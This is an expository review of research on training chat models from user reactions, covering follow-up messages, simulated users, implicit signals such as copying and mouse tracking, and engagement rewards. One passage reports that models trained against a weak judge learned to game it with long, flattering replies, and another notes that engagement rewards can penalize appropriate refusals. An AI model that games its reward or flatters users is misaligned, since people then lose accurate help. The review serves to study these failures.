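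In the plot example, suppose the model draws labelled and unlabelled plots equally often, and users complain about a missing label after 40% of the unlabelled plots and, by mistake, after 1% of the labelled ones. By Bayes' rule, a complaint makes it $0.40/0.41 \approx 98\%$ likely that the plot was unlabelled. A model that used the complaint only as evidence of what it had drawn would give the unlabelled plot a higher probability, and training would reinforce the mistake. SDPO can work because the prompt tells the model to use the complaint as guidance. The experiments therefore support the method more than this theorem does.

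The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users expressed some reaction. These conversations included around 50,000 follow-up messages. These are the results for the two Qwen models, along with two of the comparisons.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
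| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| + SDPO on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| + SFT on the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| + SDPO on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| + SDPO on random WildChat conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

Most gains were small, apart from the smaller model's 8 points on AlpacaEval. Two versions of Olmo 3 7B gained about 1 to 1.5 points on that test. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard, whereas IFEval and MMLU-Pro don't depend on a judge's preferences. SFT on the same logged ChatGPT answers made the smaller model much worse, so SDPO's gains did not come from copying those answers. Even training on random conversations did little damage, although it helped less than training on selected ones.

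These comparisons don't fully establish that the users' words caused the improvement. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't compare SDPO with KTO or with rewrites. A further control would pair each answer with a follow-up message from another conversation. If scores still rose, the effect would have to come from something else, such as the added instruction. Examples the researchers inspected provide some evidence against that. A request for a more formal email produced strongly negative signals for words such as "Hey", while an unrelated arithmetic question produced signals close to zero throughout.

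### Adapting to one person

SDPO can also train a model on one person's reactions as they arrive. In one experiment, Qwen3 4B summarized online posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. Qwen3 8B played the user and reacted briefly to each summary, and SDPO used the reactions to update the model. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95% of the time. These rates matched or exceeded what the original model achieved when the researchers told it the user's preferences.

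When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a separate test, Qwen3 8B learned three compatible preferences, such as avoiding emojis and dropping flattery, one after another without losing the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge in that test because smaller models were too unreliable.

No real person took part in either experiment. The simulated user commented only on the preferences in its profile. The judge assessed the answers against the same profile and was instructed to ignore factual accuracy, so a summary could win by being short and casual even if it was wrong. Real users mention their preferences less consistently and mix them with new requests.

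Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that fast adaptation also carries a risk. A user who keeps pushing a model towards unsafe answers sends the same kind of signal as one who keeps asking for shorter answers, and SDPO alone can't distinguish between them. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that accompanies the follow-up message to guide how the model interprets the user's reaction, but they didn't test this.

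## Experiments with simulated users

Chat logs record how people reacted to the answers they got, but not how they would have reacted to the different answers a model gives as training changes it. For example, if someone asked for a plot of sales figures and a new version of the model draws a bar chart, no log contains that person's reply to the chart.

Paying people to reply to every trial answer would soon become too expensive. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid participants 10 dollars each for conversations that averaged 28 minutes. Suppose a developer wants to try four answers to each of 1,000 requests and see three continuations of every answer. At that rate, the 12,000 conversations would cost 120,000 dollars and take about 5,600 hours. The developer would also need new conversations as the model changed.

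A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation. It can reply to any answer cheaply and at any time, but its replies are guesses. They are useful for training only if they resemble what people would say, or at least teach the assistant something that helps when it talks to people.

### Training a model to write the user's turns

Most simulators are ordinary assistant models told to play a user. Assistants often write poor user turns, as Shekkizhar and colleagues found, so Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) trained a model specifically for this role. They trained UserLM-8b from the base version of Llama 3 8B on about 344,000 WildChat conversations.

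GPT-4o first summarized what each user wanted, leaving out the details. Without such a summary, the researchers couldn't steer the simulator towards a task. With a complete description, it merely repeated what they had given it. They then reversed the usual mask, so that only the user's turns counted toward the loss. For a conversation with $K$ answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{K} \log p_\theta(o_t \mid g, o_0, y_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, y_t)$$

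where $g$ is the summary and the last item, $o_K$, is a marker for the end of the conversation. If the user in the plot example leaves after getting the corrected plot, the conversation provides three training examples. The model learns to ask for a plot, to complain when it has no axis labels, and to leave when it does. Leaving therefore becomes something the model has to predict.

Naous and colleagues first measured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between four equally likely tokens. On messages from WildChat users who were not in the training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 21.4 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations between people and chat models, the figures were 7.4 and 36.3. UserLM-8b learned how users write,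 but a model can lower its perplexity by matching their style without predicting what they will object to.

The table shows the results of six further tests of specific behaviours, on a scale of 0 to 100. Overlap with the summary measures how much the simulator copies the wording it was given, so a lower score is better for that test.

| Simulator | Variety of first messages | Overlap with summary | Ends at the right time | Looks human-written | Stays in the user's role | Sticks to its request |
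|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 38.9 | 71.0 |
| UserLM-1b | 90.9 | 3.1 | 56.8 | 79.0 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6 | 2.7 | 63.5 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| People | 94.0 | 1.7 | – | 90.2 | – | – |

In the test of the user's role, the simulator asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks for the answer. As the simulator, GPT-4o left the user's role and answered its own question 61% of the time. In the last test, the assistant suggests a different topic, and the simulator should refuse. Neither test has a human baseline. Some people would give the answer if they knew it, or accept the new topic, so a score near 100 may not be the most realistic.

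In tests by Naous and colleagues, a stronger assistant was not reliably a better user simulator. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests and worse on the other three, and the larger of two Llama assistants beat the smaller one on three. These results are too mixed to support their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. The larger UserLM, however, did better than the smaller one on all six tests.

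The researchers also had each simulator bring maths and programming problems to GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic because UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more. But UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in each problem, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o simulator, and it often added requirements of its own. No assistant can reliably solve a problem if the user leaves out necessary facts. Nobody tested how well people did when they brought the same problems to GPT-4o, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth.

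### Rewarding similarity or predicting the actual words

UserLM learns by predicting people's exact words, which may seem too strict, since someone could express the same reaction in many ways. Alternatively, the simulator can write its own reply, and a judge can assess whether it means the same as the real one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared the two approaches, each with and without written reasoning before the reply.

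They used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people, and Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model. Under the judge's reward, a reply scored up to 1 for having the same meaning as the real reply and up to 1 for including the same information. Under the other reward, the model learned to make the real reply more probable. Without reasoning, this is ordinary SFT. With reasoning, training maximizes the right-hand side of

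$$\log p_\theta(o \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p_\theta(h \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(o \mid x, h)\big]$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the real reply and $h$ the reasoning. The model samples several pieces of reasoning, and training favours those that make the real reply more probable. Suppose the real reply has a probability of 20% after one piece of reasoning and 5% after another. The logarithms are −1.6 and −3.0, with an average of −2.3, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The model gets no credit for reasoning that sounds insightful but doesn't help it predict what the person said.

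In the table, a log-probability closer to zero means better prediction. The last column shows how often annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one, so 50% would mean they had no preference overall.

| Reward | Reasoning | Log-probability of real reply | Preferred to real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge | No | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge | Yes | −10.2 | 0% |
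| Likelihood of real reply | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real reply | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Both models trained with the judge got steadily better scores from it while becoming worse at predicting people. They wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of unnecessary affirmations. Reasoning made the problem worse, because it helped the model find replies that the judge scored highly.

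The judge was the same 3B model that the researchers were training, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit. The difference between the two models trained on likelihood is also too small to mean much, since only two annotators compared 100 samples. But the judge's reward failed by far more than either limitation would explain. Predicting people's actual words therefore looks like the safer way to train a simulator, although these conversations were between people, not with an assistant.

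### Scoring an answer by what might follow

CollabLLM uses a simulator to train the assistant, in four steps:

1. The assistant writes several possible answers at one point in a conversation.
2. A simulator, GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to play a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation from each answer. The assistant writes its own later turns.
3. A formula scores each of the resulting conversations as a whole.
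4. Training favours answers whose continuations score well on average.

In the notation used earlier, the reward for answer $y_t$ in context $x_t$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y_t \mid x_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R_{\text{task}}(x_t, y_t, f \mid g) - \min(\lambda N, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}(x_t, y_t, f)\big]$$

where $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal. The first term measures whether the conversation achieved the goal, for example by running the final code. The second is a penalty for length, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. In the third, a model judges how engaging the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1.

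In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Answer A provides the code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. Answer B asks about the settings first. A judge of single answers prefers A because it looks more complete. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that conversations that continue from A usually end with faulty code (scored 0), a length penalty of 0.6 and an engagement score of 0.4, for a total of −0.2. If those that continue from B end with working code (scored 1), a penalty of 0.4 and an engagement score of 0.8, B's total is 1.4. B is then rewarded for working code that appears only later in the conversation.

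The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task, in which the simulated user wanted a document resembling an existing article, a working program or the solution to a maths problem. The first three columns below show how closely the final document matched the article, how often the code passed its tests and how often the solution was correct. The fourth shows another model's rating of how interactive the conversations about documents were.

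| Version | Document match | Code passes | Maths correct | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| SFT on the best simulated conversations | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| DPO with new simulations during training | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% on the tasks themselves. The absolute gains over the version told to ask questions were about 2 to 4 points, from a low starting point. Interactivity increased much more, but this is less surprising because the training reward also included a model-generated rating of engagement.

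On the document task, looking up to three simulated turns ahead worked better than applying the same kind of reward to the immediate answer alone. Shani and colleagues found no such benefit in their simulated lessons, possibly because their judgements went out of date as the teacher changed. CollabLLM's online version avoids this by simulating new continuations throughout training.

It's less clear that the model learned when to ask. The researchers took a version trained only on programming and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Both rates roughly tripled, so training mostly made the model ask more often and only slightly improved its judgement about when a question is worth asking.

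### CollabLLM with people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original, the original with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original and spent 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original fell after the sixth turn, while CollabLLM's rose as the conversation went on.

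Participants' comments suggest why. Someone who used the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a CollabLLM user praised it for raising points they had never thought of. Another CollabLLM user said it asked for information they had already given. The version instructed to ask questions got a similar complaint, and people took longer with it than with either of the others.

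The study is good evidence that an assistant can learn something from a simulator that is useful to people. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated reactions, because no participants used a version trained with the same reward on immediate answers. A reward for engaging conversations might have produced some of the improvement without any simulated user.

### Giving credit at each reaction

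CollabLLM has to simulate a continuation for every answer it scores. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead use reactions that already occur during a simulated conversation. They trained customer service agents, assistants that can also use tools such as a booking database. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

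A single reward at the end of a conversation gives every step the same credit. If an agent asks the right question but later cancels the wrong order, training discourages both. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second reward based on the user's next message. It is +1 if the simulated user confirms something, reveals information the agent asked for or ends the conversation satisfied. It is −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the reaction is vague.

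The method runs several conversations from the same request and compares them. Let $A_k$ be how far the outcome of conversation $k$ is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and let $B_{k,q}$ be the same measure for the user's reaction to step $q$. The training signal for that step is

$$A_{k,q} = A_k + \lambda B_{k,q}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Suppose one of four conversations succeeds. Its $A_k$ is about 1.73, and each failure's is about −0.58. If the users react well to step 2 in two of the conversations and badly in the other two, $B_{k,2}$ is 1 or −1. In a failed conversation, a step that got a good reaction then has a signal of −0.08, so training barely discourages it, while a step that got a bad reaction has a signal of −1.08 and is strongly discouraged. The reactions also help when all the conversations in a group have the same outcome, which makes every $A_k$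 zero. This happened in 31% to 39% of groups.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with one that used only the final outcome. They kept everything else the same, including the simulator, and trained each version three times. They tested the models on nine sets of tasks from τ-bench, a family of benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the two telecom sets averaged separately from the other seven.

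| Model and reward | Telecom | Other seven sets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, outcome only | 30.3 | 35.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, outcome and reactions | 47.4 | 38.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, outcome only | 38.5 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, outcome and reactions | 83.2 | 44.0 | 52.7 |

The overall gains of 5.9 and 10.2 points come mainly from telecom. Outside telecom, reactions added 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. In the telecom tasks, the agent tells users to change settings on their own phones, and their next message reports whether the change worked. A customer who asks for a refund often can't see whether the agent changed the right database entry, so their reaction is less informative.

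In one control experiment, the researchers assigned the reactions at random, and in another they moved each reaction by one step. Both changes removed the whole benefit, so the benefit depended on what the users said and when they said it. However, each control used a single training run, and part of the test with moved reactions didn't finish. Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments with real follow-up messages had no control of this kind.

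The method was easier to use with the simulator than it would be with people, because the simulator labelled its own reactions as it wrote them. A developer using real messages would need a classifier to label the reactions, and classifiers missed a large share of the feedback in chat logs. A person may also change their mind for reasons unrelated to the agent. Zhao and colleagues did not test their agents with real users.

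### Learning the simulator's habits

An assistant trained against one simulator may learn to please only that simulator. For example, if the simulated user never tires of questions, the assistant isn't penalized in training for asking ten in a row, but a real person might leave after the third.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this objection directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with the same reinforcement learning method and judges, changing only the simulator. Three of the four simulators were a 14B model playing a user: one with plain instructions, one that started from a real user's first message, and one with a randomly chosen personality, such as being impatient. The fourth was the same 14B model after SFT on WildChat users' messages, much like UserLM.

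The researchers tested each assistant with the simulator used in its training and with a new one that they had fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. The first two columns show how much each assistant improved on the original, in points out of 100. The third shows how often it beat the original on WildBench, as judged by other models. For the last column, 283 people each wrote a text with two assistants at once, choosing the better answer at each turn.

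| Simulator in training | Gain with that simulator | Gain with the unfamiliar one | Wins on WildBench | People's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 20.0 | 11.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 23.5 | 13.6 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with personalities | 20.7 | 15.7 | 61.3% | – |
| SFT on users' messages | 21.6 | 21.7 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

All four assistants improved by a similar amount when tested with the simulator they had trained with. With a simulator none of them had trained with, those trained with role-playing simulators lost a quarter to two fifths of that gain, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator lost none. This comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, because it and the new simulator were both trained on WildChat. But the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also scored highest with each of the role-playing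 simulators, which it had not trained with either.

People had no overall preference between the original assistant and the one trained with plain role-play, even though the role-play assistant had gained 11.9 points with an unfamiliar simulator. The judges that measured this gain had also scored the assistants during training, so part of it may only show that the assistant had learned what those judges rated highly. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time over the original and 57.3% of the time over the role-play one.

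Making the fine-tuned simulator larger helped significantly, but making the role-playing model larger didn't, even though larger models write more fluently. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the original on 75% of WildBench requests. The advantage of fine-tuning was greatest in creative writing and close to zero in maths and programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person.

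These results are compatible with CollabLLM's success with people, although it too used a role-playing simulator. Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant, measured success on the task directly, and told their simulator to imitate typical user behaviour. Suh and colleagues' participants tested only the plainest form of role-play. It is also unclear why the fine-tuned simulator worked better. It may be closer to real users, or it may be more varied and difficult, which often makes training more robust. Training against an equally varied simulator that doesn't resemble people would help distinguish these explanations.

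### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same instructions and the same agent. The simulators tended to be too cooperative. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also gave more details upfront and were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

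This made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, the highest rate being 77.8%. The participants were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake, so actual customers might be even less patient.

UserLM-8b did poorly in this comparison, scoring 62.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people. GPT-4o scored 71.2, the best simulator 76.0, and people compared with each other 92.7. UserLM-8b included almost twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The researchers attribute its problems to difficulty following complex instructions. Naous and colleagues had trained it with short summaries of what users wanted, whereas τ-bench gives the customer a detailed brief. Fine-tuning on real messages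 may therefore help mainly when the simulator's task resembles the conversations it learned from.

Telling a simulator about its faults didn't fix them either. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues added their findings to GPT-5-mini's instructions, some habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The score relies partly on word lists, so small differences mean little, but there is no evidence that the instructions helped overall.

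The same study raises doubts about the rewards used with simulators. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did. τ-bench's automatic database check also often differed from the participants' judgments. Among conversations that the check marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. They considered a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Zhao and colleagues trained on this kind of check, so their results show that agents met the benchmark's criteria, not that customers would have been satisfied.

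Simulated users can make some tasks look easier than they are with real people, and others harder. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 τ-bench shopping tasks. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it never completed with a simulated user, and with only 39% on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this pattern is an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted them by results from five simulated runs, and if the agent failed all five by bad luck, it would probably do better in a sixth.

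Differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated results also differed more from real ones for the second group, by an average of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. An assistant trained against one typical simulated user could therefore improve on average while still serving some people badly, as in the cover letter example.

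Such gaps also exist outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on programming and writing tasks and reports that the simulators miss some common behaviours and produce others that real users don't show. As a first step towards a remedy, it combines two simulators with different weaknesses.

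### Testing the tests of simulators

Developers need to detect these faults before they train on a simulator's reactions. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways to test whether existing measures would reveal the faults. One version stopped too early, another pursued the wrong goal, and another accepted broken work. Each of three sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were even higher for the simulated users that accepted broken work than for the undamaged ones.

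That fault would be especially harmful in training, because the assistant would get good reactions to bad work. A simulator with this fault can still sound natural, so measures of style can't rule it out. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they designed those measures after learning which faults the others missed.

They then compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games. One simulator ranked agents most accurately, but a different one behaved most like the users it represented. The study didn't train any assistants, so it is unknown which of these qualities matters more for training. Suh and colleagues' method answers that question more directly, but it requires training an assistant against each simulator and then recruiting people to talk to it.

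## Ratings and behavioural signals from deployed systems

Many real users react without writing a sentence. Someone who gets a plot of sales figures might click a thumbs-up, copy the plot into a report, press a button for a new version or close the window. Companies can record these reactions from millions of users at little cost.

Unlike the complaint about the y-axis, these reactions don't explain what was wrong. A heart or a thumbs-up is at least a judgement, but people rarely give one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. Leaving and mouse movements produce far more data, because every conversation ends and reading on a computer usually involves a mouse, but they give only implicit feedback.

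### Answers that nobody copies

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two statistical problems with such data. Using copying as its example, it notes that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely a message from a casual chat. The table illustrates the consequences with made-up numbers.

| | Factual answers | Chat messages |
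|---|---|---|
| Shown to users | 100 | 100 |
| Satisfied the user | 60 | 80 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 50% | 5% |
| Copied | 30 | 4 |
| Satisfied the user but not copied | 30 of 70 (43%) | 76 of 96 (79%) |

The first problem is that a missing reaction, like silence in chat logs, doesn't mean disapproval. A developer who counts every uncopied message as bad will conclude that 30% of the factual answers and 4% of the chat messages were good. The true shares are 60% and 80%, so a reward model trained on these labels would wrongly score factual answers higher than chat messages.

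The second problem is that users react to some kinds of response more than others, so a single correction for silent users doesn't work. Of the 140 satisfied users, 34 copied something, or about 24%. Dividing the number of copies for each kind of response by 24% gives an estimate of 124 satisfied users for the 100 factual answers and 16 for the 100 chat messages. The developer needs a separate copying rate for each kind of response, which the log doesn't contain.

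### Estimating approval and copying together

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to estimate both quantities from the text. One small network estimates $p$, the probability that a response satisfies the user. Another estimates $q$, the probability that the user would copy a satisfying response. The probability of a copy is then $pq$, and the probability that an uncopied response satisfied the user anyway is

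$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

For the factual answers, $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.5, which gives $0.3/0.7 \approx 43\%$, as in the table. Training counts each copied answer as good and each uncopied one as 43% good and 57% bad. This adds up to $30 + 0.43 \times 70 \approx 60$ good answers, the correct number. A similar calculation updates $q$, and the two steps alternate throughout training.

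Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would get from knowing every user's true opinion. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are already right, which copies alone can't guarantee. Suppose the networks start with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 1$. They still predict 30 copies, but the formula now gives no satisfied users among the other 70, so the estimate of $p$ stays at 0.3. If they start with $p = 1$ and $q = 0.3$, it stays at 1. All three pairs fit the data equally well because the data depend only on the product of $p$ and $q$. Only something else, such as the networks' starting point, their limited flexibility or a survey of users, can favour the right pair.

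The method also assumes that copying an answer always signals approval, though people sometimes copy one to show a colleague how bad it is. And it assumes that, for a given request and response, how likely a user is to react doesn't depend on whether they are satisfied.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets in which every response already had a rating. They simulated who would react, hid the other ratings and measured how well the reward model predicted them. The measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

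| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count no reaction as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting silence as disapproval, which several older methods also achieve. When the researchers stopped ImplicitRM from learning $q$, its score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65, so estimating $q$ helped in these tests. But as they describe the simulation, the chance that a user reacts depends on whether the user liked the response, not on the kind of request. The tests therefore don't reproduce the difference between factual questions and casual chat that motivated the method.

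Better reward estimates also improved training. Qwen2.5 7B, trained on ImplicitRM's scores, responded safely to 92.6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 83.8% when silence counted as disapproval and 90.6% with the best alternative. The results are easy to check because these datasets record whether each rating was positive, but real copying may not follow the simulated pattern.

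### Mouse movements and gaze

A system can record how users read an answer, even when they copy nothing from it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked chat models at least three questions about each. For 695 of the 1,336 questions, they saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. Meanwhile, the website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where on the screen the worker was looking.

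People tended to read more of the answers they liked and spend longer on them. The mouse followed the eyes closely for medium and long answers, because workers had to scroll, but only weakly for short ones. The researchers turned these traces into features, such as the last character a worker reached, and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict each choice.

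| Information available to the predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| Text, mouse and gaze, all features | 61% |
| Text and gaze, selected features | 61% |
| Text and mouse, selected features | 63% |
| Text, mouse and gaze, selected features | 64% |

The main result, a rise from 55% to 64%, probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the predictor. The version with all features avoids this problem and reached 61%. With 695 pairs, each percentage has a sampling uncertainty of about two points, so the traces seem to carry some information about preferences, but not much.

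Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12, compared with 0.19 for predictions that used both mouse and gaze and 0.35 for those that used the mouse without gaze. The most accurate predictor therefore didn't produce the best models. The researchers suspect the gaze data added webcam noise to the training.

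Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11. The researchers used a different loss here because the stated choices, unlike the predictions, had no confidence values for the DPO variant to use. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that mouse activity is more informative than a direct answer.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, this predictor can't score a new answer until someone has moved a mouse over it. It can label pairs from a log, but a developer who changes the model has to collect new mouse traces.

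The sample is also small and unusual. The researchers removed 24 of the 83 participants, mainly because of poor gaze data and weak summaries of what they had read. Many of the remaining 59 were experienced workers, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and write a summary afterwards. Someone who wants a quick answer at work may instead skim a good answer and study a confusing one.

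The workers agreed to the recording, and the researchers stored no video and removed the workers' identifiers from the released data. Users of a commercial product might not get that choice. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Unlike clicking a thumbs-up, scrolling is unavoidable when someone reads a long answer on a computer. A record of what someone lingered on could also reveal more than which answer they preferred, for example if the conversation was about an illness.

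### Keeping users in the conversation

One of the first large field tests of training on behaviour came from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on what users did after each message. They left the chatbot, which was based on the open model GPT-J 6B, unchanged. It wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

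In a thirty-day test, different groups of new users got reward models trained on different signals. The table shows the change compared with a group with no reward model. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
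| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. A reply can keep someone typing because it is interesting, but also because it is confusing or ends with a question. Asking for a different reply is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, and avoiding replies that led to such requests apparently gave people more reason to come back.

Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of the ratings on the platform were four stars out of four, so the few low ratings carried most of the information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by about 10%.

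These experiments measured only engagement, so they can't show whether people enjoyed the extra time or later regretted it. A company that runs a companion app has a commercial reason not to distinguish between the two. The published paper is also a draft, with placeholders where some results should be.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues used a signal that looks more like approval. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. They treated messages without a heart as negative examples, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues warn against.

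The shortcut does no harm if the aim is to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. But hearts are a narrow kind of approval. People gave them mostly for emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and sometimes lowered the scores of appropriate refusals.

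Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay, so this doesn't show that more hearts make people stay.

The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with reinforcement learning. All three got rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta compared them in an A/B test, randomly assigning users to versions, with at least a million user messages per version.

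| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because the assignment was random and the versions shared a training recipe, this is good evidence that the weight on hearts caused the change. The increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages with the first version to 1,280 with the last.

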